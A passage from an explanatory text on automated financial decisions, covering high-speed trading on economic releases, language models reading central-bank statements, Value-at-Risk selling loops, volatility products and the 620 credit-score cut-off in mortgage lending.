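*Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2018) covers two of the most heavily traded American investments: SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades like a share, and E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the same index. Both responded to surprises in the releases within five milliseconds, and trading became more than a hundred times as intense after a release. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, so programs must have made the first trades. This is much stronger evidence of automatic trading than there is for the AP hoax.

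The profits were small. Trading quickly on a release earned roughly $19,000 in SPY and $50,000 in E-mini futures. According to the 2016 draft, these are totals across all the traders involved, before commissions and the cost of the data feed. A firm that won only a small share could easily lose money on its subscription.

Profits were low partly because the fast buyers and sellers faced equally fast opponents. Dealers known as *market makers* offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. If good news arrives and a dealer hasn't raised its prices, a faster program can buy from the dealer at the old price and resell at a profit. But the dealers use programs too, and they change their prices as soon as the figure arrives. The published study found that prices increasingly moved because dealers responded directly to the news, rather than because someone had traded. The profits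 from speed didn't grow over the period, even though markets became faster.

Delay still reduces a trading program's profits. Scholtus and colleagues simulated traders in the S&P 500 fund around 707 release times from 2009 to 2011. They gave each trader a signal showing whether the index would be higher or lower one minute later, replaced a chosen share of those signals with wrong ones, and then delayed the trades.

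| Share of signals that were correct | Loss per release from a 300-millisecond delay | Loss per release from a one-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.26 basis points | 0.61 basis points |
| 100% | 0.44 basis points | 1.04 basis points |

Over all the releases, the 300-millisecond delay cost the hypothetical trader who was always right a total of 3.08%, and the one-second delay cost 7.33%. At 80% accuracy, waiting a second cost about an eighth of the strategy's total return. Even an automatic check that took a fraction of a second would reduce the return.

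### Two seconds' notice of the Michigan survey

The University of Michigan surveys American households and publishes an index of their confidence in the economy. From 2007, Thomson Reuters had the exclusive right to distribute it. The company sent the index to about a dozen high-speed trading firms at 9:54:58 am and to its other clients at 9:55:00. Hu and colleagues report that each of the early clients paid over $6,000 a month for the two-second lead. Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement in July 2013, under pressure from New York's attorney general.

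This lets researchers see what happens when only the fastest programs have the news. From January 2009 to June 2013, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 E-mini contracts in the second beginning at 9:54:58, compared with 87 a second at quiet times. When the index was disappointing, prices fell by 10.4 basis points in that second, and almost nine-tenths of the fall came in the first 200 milliseconds. Prices hardly moved in the following second, so they already reflected the index when everyone else received it.

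Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with a survey of service companies by the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), which gave no one early access. A one-standard-deviation surprise in either survey moved prices by about 8 basis points in the first second. Over the next four seconds, prices moved another 3 basis points in the same direction after the ISM survey but did not move significantly further after the Michigan one. Once Thomson Reuters stopped selling early access to the Michigan index, prices began to drift similarly after its release. Volatility had also settled faster while early access lasted.

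This is probably because the fast firms traded mainly with one another during those two seconds and finished adjusting the price before slower investors joined in. Hu and colleagues conclude that early access reduced the fast firms' advantage over everyone else. That conclusion depends on slower investors knowing about the arrangement and staying out of the market until 9:55:00. Thomson Reuters advertised it to high-speed traders, but press reports in 2013 suggested that many other investors hadn't heard of it, so any who traded at 9:54:58 may have got a bad price.

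Researchers also disagree about whether the early clients made much money. The 2016 draft by Chordia and colleagues found no sign of extra profits from early access in the fund or the futures. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that traders who bought or sold individual Nasdaq shares at the quoted prices during the two seconds made substantial profits. Both findings could be right, because dealers in the most popular index investments compete fiercely to update their prices, while those in individual shares may be slower to react to a national survey.

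### Reading a central bank's words

The same kind of program can use numbers published by central banks. Several times a year, the Federal Reserve's policymakers publish their projections of future interest rates. To use invented figures, if the median projection for next year is 3.4% and investors expected 3.1%, a program can treat the difference as a surprise. Unlike a payroll figure, the projection is a forecast, and the people who publish it also set the interest rate. That makes it hard to tell how much publishing a projection changes the economy and how much the projection reveals what policymakers already planned to do.

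Statements, minutes and press conferences are harder for a program to use. One approach is to label each sentence *hawkish* if it points towards higher interest rates, *dovish* if towards lower ones, and neutral otherwise. A program could then subtract the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones, divide by the total and compare the result with the score of the previous statement. But economists don't publish a consensus forecast of a statement's tone, so the program's owners have to estimate what investors expected.

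*LabelFusion-TS* (2026) uses a simple labelling step. It reuses a prompt, published by Shah and colleagues in 2023, that asks a language model to act as an expert and classify one sentence from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The model must put the label on the first line of its reply and a short explanation on the second, and software reads only the first line. When the researchers used this prompt to label 13,017 sentences, the software could extract a label from 99.98% of the replies, but this figure does not measure how often the labels were correct.

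Accuracy is harder because the meaning of central bankers' words depends so much on context. "The labour market has strengthened" may be a reason to raise interest rates, even though it sounds like good news. *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (2025) cites research by central banks in which language models with specialised training matched human accuracy at this task. Its own method adds economic reasoning about how policy works and an estimate of the model's uncertainty. A firm could use that estimate to stop a program from trading on a doubtful reading.

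*Reading Copom's Tone* (2026) applies language models to Brazil's central bank. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) uses them to predict the Federal Reserve's decisions, with several models playing committee members who hold different beliefs. The Brazilian bank Itaú has its own classifier of central-bank sentiment. These examples show that programs can label text or make forecasts from it, but not how many firms let the results trigger trades without human review.

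The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) gives the best hint that machines trade on such text. The minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting are too long and complicated for anyone to read in 15 seconds. Before 2017, the move in American share prices 15 seconds after the minutes' release seemed unrelated to the move after 15 minutes. Since then, the two have seemed to go in the same direction more often. The IMF dates the change to the introduction of large language models.

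The date is weak evidence of the cause. Older programs that count words could also have improved after 2017, and investors may have become better at predicting the minutes' contents. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes only eight times a year, so the comparison covers few releases. The comparison still suggests that someone or some program is getting useful information from the text faster than a person could read it.

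### Writing for machine readers

People who know that a program will read their words can choose them accordingly. Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang quote Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the hedge fund company Man Group, who was coached to avoid words that might lead programs to drive down his company's share price.

Their study, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), found signs of the same behaviour in the reports that American companies file with their securities regulator. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, programs downloaded annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016, when they accounted for 78% of all downloads. The researchers identified the programs by looking for internet addresses that downloaded reports in large batches.

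Companies that expected more machine downloads of their reports made them easier for software to process, for instance by tagging tables so that a program could recognise them. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by people had no such relationship. Investors also traded sooner after the release of reports with many machine downloads, especially if the reports were easy to process.

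Easier formatting helps every reader with a computer, but changing a document's tone is more troubling. Cao and colleagues tested for this using a change in how tone was measured. Researchers and investors had long used a general list of negative words from Harvard. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, which many trading programs adopted. After that, companies with many machine readers reduced their use of the new list's negative words relative to companies with few. They made no similar change to their use of the Harvard words. Until 2010, the two groups had followed parallel trends.

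This is good evidence that companies respond to the particular rule a machine uses. Some human analysts also used the new list, and companies with many machine readers may have more such analysts among their investors, so machine readers may not explain the whole change. But the researchers found a similar shift after Google released the language model BERT in 2018, when companies with more investors who used AI reduced the negative tone that BERT could detect.

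The word list made the response rule public, so a company could improve its score by replacing a listed word with an unlisted one, even if its business was no better. Fear of lawsuits limits this. Companies at higher risk of being sued changed their tone less, while those that needed to raise money soon changed it more. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that machine readers may reduce managers' freedom to shade the numbers in financial statements, which are easier to check than tone.

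Central banks could go further and test a draft on simulated readers to see how markets might interpret it, as Collodel (2025) suggests in *Interpreting the Interpreter*. Collodel had a language model play 30 traders reading the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference. The more the simulated traders disagreed, the more a market in interest-rate contracts tended to swing. Across 293 events from 1998 to 2026, the correlation was about 0.5, so disagreement accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in the swings. The model may have picked up accounts of past market reactions during its training, so its record on future press conferences would be a fairer test. A bank that relied on the method would also be choosing words partly for their effect on a model, which some of its real readers may be using too.

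### Whether speed distorts prices

If fast programs pushed prices to the wrong level, prices should soon move back, as they did when RavenPack wrongly marked articles as important. After the scheduled surveys that Hu and colleagues studied, prices instead stayed at the level they reached in the first second or moved a little further in the same direction. On ordinary official figures, then, the programs seem mostly to speed up a price change that would have happened anyway.

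Faster trading can still make markets worse in other ways. Scholtus and colleagues found that around a release, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, volatility rose and there were fewer offers to trade, though the news itself could have caused much of this. The relationship between automated activity and market conditions depended on how they measured that activity. More activity near the best available prices went with better conditions on every measure except trading volume. More activity across the whole range of offers went with higher volume and more offers, but also wider gaps and higher volatility. They couldn't observe the programs directly, so they inferred automated activity from signs such as orders cancelled within a tenth of a second.

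A common worry is that programs with similar rules will all rush the same way. Corsetti, Lafarguette and Mehl (2019), in *Fast trading and the virtue of entropy*, found more variety than this would suggest. They looked at how seven pairs of currencies responded to about 150 announcements in early 2015, and measured the diversity of the prices that traders quoted by their *entropy*:

entropy = −Σ *sᵢ* log₂ *sᵢ*

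Here *sᵢ* is the share of quotes at price *i*. Entropy is zero if every quote is at the same price and two if the quotes are spread evenly over four prices.

Quotes were more diverse when fast trading made up a larger share of the total. A reform of the daily *fixing*, a reference exchange rate based on trading at around 4 pm in London, provided a test of which caused which. In February 2015, the fixing's organisers lengthened its calculation window from one minute to five, which gave fast traders less reason to crowd into it. A peak in diversity during the fixing then disappeared, which suggests that fast trading had raised diversity rather than the reverse. Because the test concerns the fixing, it is less direct evidence about what happens after news.

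More diverse quotes also went with smaller disruptions from news. On the economics website VoxEU, Corsetti and colleagues report that a 10% increase in entropy reduced the harmful effect of news on one measure of trading costs by over 60%. They think the scattered quotes may confuse traders who follow trends and make them hesitate before joining a rush, though they didn't observe this hesitation. They say the effect needs further study in times of market stress.

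The race for speed is also expensive, even when prices are accurate. One company spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip for a message by three milliseconds. Firms make such investments partly for *latency arbitrage*, which means trading against a price before its owner can update it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, treat this as the negative side of high-speed trading. The wider economy seems to gain little from learning the monthly jobs figures three milliseconds sooner.

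The case for speed is weaker when programs read text. If a feed sends out a wrong payroll figure, traders can check it against the official one, but central banks don't publish an official score for how hawkish their statements are. The IMF's finding about the Federal Reserve's minutes can't show whether the programs read them correctly. Slower investors may take the first price movement as a sign of what the minutes mean, in which case prices after 15 seconds and after 15 minutes could match because both reflect the same mistake.

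## Risk forecasts that force traders to sell

Unlike a payroll figure, market volatility can change when programs trade on a forecast of it, because volatility is the size of price movements and selling moves prices. Banks, investment funds and clearing houses have rules that use volatility forecasts to limit what a trader may hold or to set the collateral a trader must provide. When the forecast rises, many traders may have to sell at once, and their selling can help produce the predicted price swings.

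### From a volatility forecast to a maximum position

Many of these rules use *Value-at-Risk* (VaR). *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) defines it as the smallest loss for which the chance of losing more stays below a chosen level. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one day in a hundred, but it doesn't indicate how much more.

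If returns follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and average about zero, then

VaR = 2.33 × σ × position

Here σ is the forecast daily volatility, meaning the standard deviation of daily returns, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that matches 99%. A limit on VaR is therefore also a limit on the position:

maximum position = VaR limit ÷ (2.33 × σ)

With a $10 million limit and a forecast of 1%, a trading desk can hold about $429 million. If the forecast rises to 2%, it can hold only about $215 million. A desk that held the full $429 million must then sell about half of it, even though it has lost no money, while a desk that held $200 million does not have to sell anything. The limit is a trigger, but its effect is milder than that of most collateral clauses, because a desk that is slightly over the limit has to sell only a little.

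VaR limits are less automatic than Disney's interest step-up. According to its *Market Risk Management*, the Japanese banking group Mizuho bases its main subsidiaries' limits on the capital it allocates to them and leaves important decisions about market risk to their boards. A program can calculate each day's VaR, but a manager may be able to raise a limit or give a desk time to sell. Regulation makes such exceptions harder. In 2004, the large American investment banks adopted capital rules based on VaR, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics.

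### Ten desks selling at once

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten identical desks each hold $429 million of an asset when the forecast doubles to 2%, and that every $1 billion they sell lowers the price by 2%. Together the desks sell about $2.15 billion, and the price falls by about 4.3%.

The fall then enters the next forecast. A common method is the exponentially weighted average, which gives recent days more weight than older ones:

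new σ² = 0.94 × old σ² + 0.06 × (latest return)²

The investment bank J.P. Morgan popularised the weight of 0.94 in the 1990s. With an old forecast of 2% and a return of −4.3%, the new forecast is about 2.2%, and the maximum position falls again, to about $195 million. Each desk still holds about $205 million, so it must sell more.

The second round is much smaller than the first only because the forecast changes slowly. If the desks gave the latest return half of the total weight, the result would be very different.

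| After the first sales | Old forecast has 0.94 of the weight | Old forecast has 0.50 of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| New volatility forecast | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Maximum position per desk | $195 million | $128 million |
| Further sales by all ten desks | $108 million | $772 million |
| Further fall in price | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Next volatility forecast | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Next maximum position per desk | $201 million | $165 million |

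In both cases the forecast then falls and the desks can buy again. With the faster method, they sell a large amount one day and may buy back half of it the next.

If the price falls steadily while the desks sell, each desk loses about $14 million in the first round. That is more than the $10 million limit, even though the desks caused the whole fall by selling to comply with that limit.

The example makes the loop look stronger than it usually is. Real desks hold different assets, are seldom all at their limits and may sell over several days. A lower price also attracts buyers, so part of the fall may reverse. But the example also leaves out the loss from whatever first raised the forecast, the cut in limits that may follow when a bank loses capital, and the chance that buyers disappear in a panic, which would make each sale move the price further.

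### Volatility as a fixed point

Economists call the extra risk that comes from traders' own reactions *endogenous risk*. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, worked out how large this risk would be if everyone understood the feedback loop and allowed for it.

Their model has two groups of investors. Banks care only about expected profit, but their VaR can't exceed their capital. "Value investors", such as households and pension funds, buy more of a risky asset as its price falls, and random shocks change how much they want. The banks would happily take any profitable risk, so any caution they show comes from the limit. Because they always use their full allowance,

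banks' holding = *V* ÷ (α × σ)

where *V* is their total capital and α plays the same part as 2.33 above.

A gain or loss changes the banks' capital, which changes what they can hold, which moves the price. It also changes volatility itself, and so tightens or loosens the limit on every dollar of capital. The volatility of the price must therefore satisfy

σ = fundamental volatility + (*V* ÷ α²δ) × (σ + *V* × dσ/d*V*)

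Fundamental volatility is what the value investors' shocks would cause without any banks. A larger δ means that value investors absorb more of the asset when its price falls. Since σ appears on both sides, the volatility that banks perceive has to equal the volatility that their trading produces. It is a fixed point, as in the default examples earlier, but for a whole market instead of one company. Danielsson and colleagues found an exact solution:

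σ = fundamental volatility × *w* × e^(−*w*) × Ei(*w*), where *w* = α²δ ÷ *V*

Ei is a standard mathematical function called the exponential integral, and *w* compares the size of the value investors with that of the banks. In the researchers' numerical example, fundamental volatility is 45%. Their formula then gives these results, with capital in arbitrary units:

| Banks' capital | Volatility |
|---|---|
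| 70 | 13% |
| 45 | 30% |
| 15 | 67% |
| 0 | 45% |

Banks with plenty of capital absorb shocks and make the market calmer than it would be without them. As they lose capital, their limits tighten and they start to sell when prices fall, so volatility rises well above its fundamental level. If they lose almost all of it, they are too small to affect the market and volatility returns to 45%.

This is why risk can look low before it rises. Low volatility means a low VaR per dollar of assets, which lets banks increase their *leverage*, the ratio of their assets to their own capital. The 13% forecast in the table is correct, but it covers only the next moment and doesn't show that the same market could reach 67% after heavy losses. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2011), by the same three researchers, argues that ordinary risk models make matters worse by treating volatility as something traders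 can't affect. According to the paper, this assumption may be harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but it leads models to underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it during a crisis.

The model also explains why unrelated assets can fall together. A bank that loses money on one asset has less capital to support the others, so it sells those too. In simulations, a shock to one asset sharply increased its correlation with an unrelated one. Samiri (2024) describes a similar effect on lending, in which a bank that expects more defaults reduces its leverage and so cuts credit by more than its lost capital alone would explain.

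### When the loop becomes unstable

Danielsson and colleagues assume that banks always perceive volatility correctly. In practice, banks estimate it from past prices, and *When Panic Makes You Blind* (Mazzarisi, Lillo and Marmi, 2018) examines the effects of this. In its model, banks frequently buy or sell assets to keep their leverage at a target, and less often update the risk estimate that sets the target. Each new estimate is the weighted average used above, with weight ω on the old estimate.

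If the banks' memory, ω, is long enough, their estimates settle at the true level of risk. Below a threshold, leverage alternates between high and low. When leverage is high, the banks' trading moves prices a lot, and a bank with a short memory concludes that the market is risky. It cuts its leverage, prices move less, and it soon concludes that the market is safe and raises its leverage again. With a still shorter memory, the cycles become more complicated and eventually chaotic.

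Illiquid assets make the loop less stable because each sale moves the price more. Looser limits do too, since they allow more leverage. In one example with ω at 0.1, raising the permitted chance of a loss beyond VaR from 5% to 6% started the cycles, and a chance of 7% or 8% led towards chaos. Cheaper diversification had a similar effect, both by making each bank's portfolio look safer, so that banks borrow more, and by making their portfolios overlap more.

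Mazzarisi and colleagues conclude that a longer memory is always stabilising if every bank adopts it. A bank that adopted one alone would mainly become slower to notice real danger, so it has little reason to do so before the others.

The exact thresholds depend on invented settings, including 30 identical banks and 60 possible investments. As a rough comparison, a weight of 0.94 a day compounds to about 0.16 over 30 days, not far above the 0.1 in the paper's example. This suggests that a standard choice made by many risk managers could affect the whole market, though it doesn't mean real markets are close to chaos.

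### Leverage and VaR in the financial crisis

Adrian and Shin tested whether banks behave as though they follow a VaR limit. They studied eight large American banks and investment banks, including Goldman Sachs and Lehman Brothers. During the financial crisis, VaR per dollar of assets rose by more than five pre-crisis standard deviations. Leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of VaR to capital, which a strict rule would hold constant, barely changed.

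Under a strict rule, leverage would also fall by about 10% when VaR per dollar rises by 10%. Adrian and Shin found that it fell by only about 4% to 5% at the five investment banks, though the relationship for the full group was close to the predicted one during the crisis.

This is good evidence that banks took less risk per dollar of capital when measured risk rose, but weaker evidence that VaR limits were the cause. Lenders may have forced the change by demanding more collateral, and in Adrian and Shin's own theory, lenders impose the leverage limit. Part of the relationship is also arithmetic, because total assets are the numerator of leverage and the denominator of VaR per dollar of assets. A change in assets alone would therefore move the two measures in opposite directions.

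The timing raises another doubt. VaR per dollar peaked in June 2009, about six months after the volatility implied by the banks' share options did, because the banks calculated VaR from past data. But the banks had made their large cuts in leverage by the end of 2008, so they must have been responding to something that changed sooner than their published VaR. The capital that the government put into banks that autumn would also have lowered leverage.

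Mizrach (2013), in *Comment on "Endogenous and Systemic Risk"*, looked for the loop at Goldman and at Bear Stearns, the first big investment bank to collapse. VaR showed no trend at either bank until the crisis was well under way, and the VaR limit doesn't seem to have constrained Bear Stearns until it began selling assets in the summer of 2007. Mizrach agreed that selling then raised volatility and led to more selling, but he thought the model couldn't explain why volatility rose so steeply, given how small the market in risky mortgages was.

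He pointed to other weaknesses at Bear Stearns. Its exposure to separate legal entities, which made its finances harder to understand, rose from 3.5% of its assets in February 2005 to 11.3% in May 2007, while Goldman's never exceeded 2%. Bear Stearns also held a growing share of assets that had no market price. In its final days, $18 billion in cash lasted less than a week as lenders withdrew, and lenders can refuse to renew a loan without a VaR limit forcing them to.

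### Japanese government bonds in 2003

The 2003 sell-off in Japanese government bonds fits the loop more closely. GlobalCapital's *Where now for JGBs?* reports that the yield on ten-year bonds rose from 0.43% in June to above 1.1% in early July and 1.675% in September. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so an investor who bought a ten-year bond at the June yield would have lost about 11% of its value by September.

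The volatility of the yield rose even faster. Typical daily changes, measured over 60-day periods, grew from 0.02 percentage points to more than 0.07, according to an analysis quoted in Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and “VaR shocks”*. A desk at its VaR limit would have had to sell about 70% of its bonds.

Japanese banks, securities dealers and foreign investors sold, and their selling led to more selling until yields were high enough to attract buyers. The buyers were mainly the postal savings system, pension funds and insurers, which were less sensitive to VaR. This difference between sellers and buyers is better evidence for the role of VaR than the price fall alone. J.P. Morgan analysts cited by Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, said that holders had to sell because their bonds exceeded internal VaR limits.

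The analysts made these comments about ten years later, when Japanese yields were jumping again and the analysts feared a repeat. They did not publish the banks' limits or records of which sales followed a breach. A bank manager who expected further losses would also have sold, and outsiders could not have told that sale from a forced one.

### Funds that trade on volatility by formula

Some investment funds leave their managers much less choice. A *volatility-target fund* might divide its target by its latest volatility forecast to decide how much of its money to put in shares. If the target and the forecast are both 10%, it invests everything, and if the forecast rises to 20%, it sells half its shares. The arithmetic is the same as for a VaR limit, but the fund applies it every day and buys again as soon as the forecast falls.

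Other products bet on volatility directly. They use futures contracts on the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in the American stock market over the next 30 days. The exchange company Cboe calculates it from the prices of share options. An *inverse* product rises when VIX futures fall, and a *leveraged* one moves by a multiple of the change in the futures. Both have to adjust their positions at the end of each day:

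futures to buy = *L* × (*L* − 1) × change in futures price × product's assets

*L* is the target multiple, which is −1 for a simple inverse product and 2 for one that doubles the change. If an inverse product has $1 billion and futures rise by 30%, it loses $300 million and should now bet only $700 million against volatility. The futures it has sold are now worth $1.3 billion, so it must buy back $600 million. A product with an *L* of 2 and the same assets must also buy $600 million. Both products therefore buy when volatility rises, even though they bet in opposite directions.

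On 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell by 4.1% and the VIX rose from about 17 to 37. VIX futures rose steeply around the close, when these products had to buy them, but share prices had already passed their low for the day. One inverse product lost more than 90% of its value, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it that month.

The products' published formulas required the purchases, and VIX futures rose most when those purchases were due. The link between a rule and a price move is therefore much stronger here than in Japan, but mainly for VIX futures. Shares fell first, and it is harder to tell how much the products added to that fall.

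Later episodes are less clear. On 5 August 2024, as Japanese shares fell by 12%, the VIX passed 65 before the American stock market opened, then closed below 39. Part of the early jump came from Cboe's method, which uses the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices for options. Those prices were far apart while few people were trading. VIX futures rose much less. A program that sold shares because the VIX had reached 65 would have been responding partly to a measurement fault.

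In April 2025, after the American tariff announcement, the VIX rose from about 21 to 52 in four trading days. Volatility-target funds had a reason to sell, but so did anyone who expected tariffs to hurt company profits. Estimates of the funds' sales usually come from banks' models of how such funds behave, so they are not fully independent evidence that the funds sell when volatility rises.

The standard forecast can force traders to sell after prices rise, because its formula squares each return and so treats gains and losses of the same size alike. On 9 April, the S&P 500 rose by 9.5% after President Trump delayed some of the tariffs. With the usual weights, that rise would have raised a forecast of 2% to 3%, and a desk at its VaR limit would have had to sell about a third of its holdings.

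### Margin calls and their floors

A *clearing house* stands between the buyer and the seller of a contract and pays one if the other defaults. Traders give it two kinds of security. *Variation margin* covers losses that have already happened. *Initial margin* covers what a trader might lose before the clearing house could close the position after a default, so it depends on a forecast of volatility. If the forecast doubles, the initial margin may double too, and a trader who can't provide the extra cash has to reduce the position.

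A trader has very little choice about meeting a margin call, since failing to pay is a default. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand warned that moving more contracts into clearing houses could therefore strengthen the selling loop. Their example is a bank with two contracts that cancel each other out. If one clearing house handles both, the bank owes no net variation margin when prices fall. If two unconnected clearing houses handle one each, the bank has to pay one of them whichever way prices move, and a rise in volatility can increase the initial margin at both.

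The largest recent test came in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. International regulators later estimated that initial margin at clearing houses rose by about $300 billion that month, and that variation margin calls peaked at about $140 billion on 9 March. Some of the $300 billion increase came from changes in traders' positions rather than higher volatility forecasts. Investors needed cash to meet the margin calls, but also because their own customers were withdrawing money and because they feared the pandemic. The margin figures therefore do not measure how much selling the margin models caused.

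One remedy is a margin floor, a minimum that applies however calm the market is. Suppose a clearing house requires margin of 2.33 times forecast volatility on a contract worth $1 million. When the forecast rises from 1% to 2%, the margin doubles from $23,300 to $46,600. If the clearing house never assumes volatility below 1.5%, the margin starts at about $35,000 and rises by only a third. The drawback is that traders tie up more money in quiet years, much as AIG would have done under contracts that required full collateral from the start.

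European Union rules offer clearing houses three ways to soften these jumps: a margin floor based on ten years of past volatility, a 25% buffer that they can run down when margins rise sharply, or a 25% weight on data from periods of stress. The buffer helps only if the clearing house is willing to use it. Danielsson and colleagues make a similar point about bank capital with the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives at a station at night and finds one taxi, whose driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

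### What VaR limits can prevent

Most of these models describe how VaR limits affect prices after a shock, but not why anyone would want the limits. *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk* (Daníelsson and Zigrand, 2007) includes a reason for having them and finds that they can make a collapse less likely.

In the model, firms may suddenly need cash from their shareholders to keep operating. Because the firms depend on one another's products, a large enough shortfall stops production everywhere. Each investor is too small to affect the outcome, so the boldest ones borrow heavily to buy shares and keep too little cash to help. VaR limits stop regulated investors from doing this. Unregulated investors end up with more of the risky assets, but price changes lead them to hold more safe assets too, and the risk of a collapse falls.

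The drawback is that the market works less well from day to day. Risk moves from investors who mind it little to those who mind it more and want a bigger discount. Prices therefore swing more, assets move together more, and each trade has a larger effect. Limits can thus amplify price movements, as Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand argue, but a more volatile market isn't necessarily closer to disaster. Mazzarisi and colleagues also find that looser limits can be destabilising, though for a different reason.

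If every financial institution has a VaR limit, a large sale may find no buyers at any price. The sale would put every possible buyer over the limit, and a lower price wouldn't help, because the limit restricts how much risk they hold, whatever they pay for it. The Japanese sell-off ended when investors less bound by VaR decided that bonds were cheap enough to buy.

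## Decisions tied to a model's score

A volatility forecast can make many traders sell the same asset at once, whereas a credit score mainly affects the person it describes. But lenders train their next scoring model on the results of past loans, so a decision about one applicant can also affect later applicants' scores.

### One score from application to retraining

The bank in the earlier loan example charges 9% interest if an applicant's estimated risk of default is under 0.20 and 14% if it is higher. Suppose it also refuses anyone at 0.35 or above. The model produces a score, the software compares it with the two cut-offs, and the applicant gets an offer or a refusal. Years later, the bank adds each borrower's repayment history to its records and trains a new model on them. With invented numbers, 1,000 applications might turn out like this:

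| Estimated risk | Applicants | Decision | Defaults the bank records | Defaults if everyone had borrowed at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.20 | 600 | Loan at 9% | 60 | 60 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 300 | Loan at 14% | 75 | 54 |
| 0.35 or above | 100 | Refusal | None | 20 |

The model overestimated the last group's risk. Only 20% of them would have defaulted, barely more than the 18% in the middle group, but the bank can't discover this because it never lent to them. It does find out about the opposite mistake, because borrowers who looked safe and then defaulted appear in its records. Retraining therefore tends to correct underestimates of risk but not overestimates.

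In the middle group, the bank sees every outcome, but its own interest rate caused 21 of the 75 defaults. A new model trained on these records would estimate the group's risk at 25%. That estimate is correct if these borrowers pay 14% but too high if they pay 9%, and it gives the bank a reason to keep charging 14%.

Fybish and Susnjak illustrate both problems but don't measure them. To solve either one, the bank would have to vary its decisions, for example by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and giving some of the middle group the lower rate, because more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Kim and Perdomo prove that a learner can find good decision rules for many goals at once, but their method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, which a lender can collect only by knowingly accepting some losses.

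### The 620 cut-off in American mortgages

Most American lenders use the FICO credit score, which ranks people by their chance of a negative credit event in the next two years. Such events range from one missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The calculation ignores income and assets.

In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution about borrowers who scored below 620. Many lenders adopted this cut-off. One of them, Advantage Mortgage, announced on its website that every loan below 620 needed a second level of review, with "no exceptions". A score below 620 thus led to closer review, but reviewers could still approve the loan.

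Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used the cut-off at 620 to study a suspected cause of the mortgage crisis. Lenders were selling most of their riskier loans to investors, a practice known as *securitization*. Investors saw the credit score and the loan's terms, but not softer information such as how secure the borrower's income seemed. A lender that expected to sell a loan therefore had less reason to collect that information. Keys and colleagues argued that investors bought loans more readily when the borrower scored 620 or above. Since people who score 619 and 621 are almost identical, any jump in defaults between them should show how easier selling affected how carefully lenders screened borrowers.

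The data covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold. Among *low-documentation* loans, where borrowers gave little or no proof of income, about 110% more had credit scores just above 620 than just below it. Interest rates and deposits hardly differed between the two groups. Yet the loans just above the cut-off defaulted more often within two years. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or 10% to 25% of the average default rate of 5%.

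The cut-off for loans with full documentation was 600. The number of loans doubled there too, but defaults didn't change significantly. This fits the explanation, because a lender with pay slips and bank statements has less left to find out about the borrower.

Borrowers with slightly better scores therefore had slightly worse results. The score probably didn't make individual borrowers less likely to repay, since the terms were the same on both sides of the cutoff. Lenders accepted some borrowers because of the score whom they would have turned away after a closer check.

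### What the jump at 620 means

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011), accepted that lenders behaved differently at the cut-off but rejected easier selling as the reason. In records that included loans the lenders had kept, the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. If a loan at 621 was no more likely to be sold than one at 619, easier selling couldn't explain the difference in defaults.

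Their own explanation is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to use the cut-offs when deciding how carefully to check a borrower, and that underwriting software then spread the rule. Because so many lenders used the same guidelines and software, they all changed their behaviour at the same score. If each had chosen its own cut-off, the jumps would have blurred into a slope.

The two sides disagreed about several pieces of evidence:

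- **State laws.** Georgia and New Jersey briefly had strict laws against predatory lending. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in loans shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards, which they put down to loans becoming harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman replied that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and they found no effect on the share of loans sold.
- **Separate markets.** Keys and colleagues objected that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans bought by private investors, who they said were the only ones to use the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.
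- **Paperwork.** Bubb and Kaufman also objected to studying low-documentation loans separately. How much proof a lender demands is part of how carefully it checks, so selecting loans this way can bias the result.

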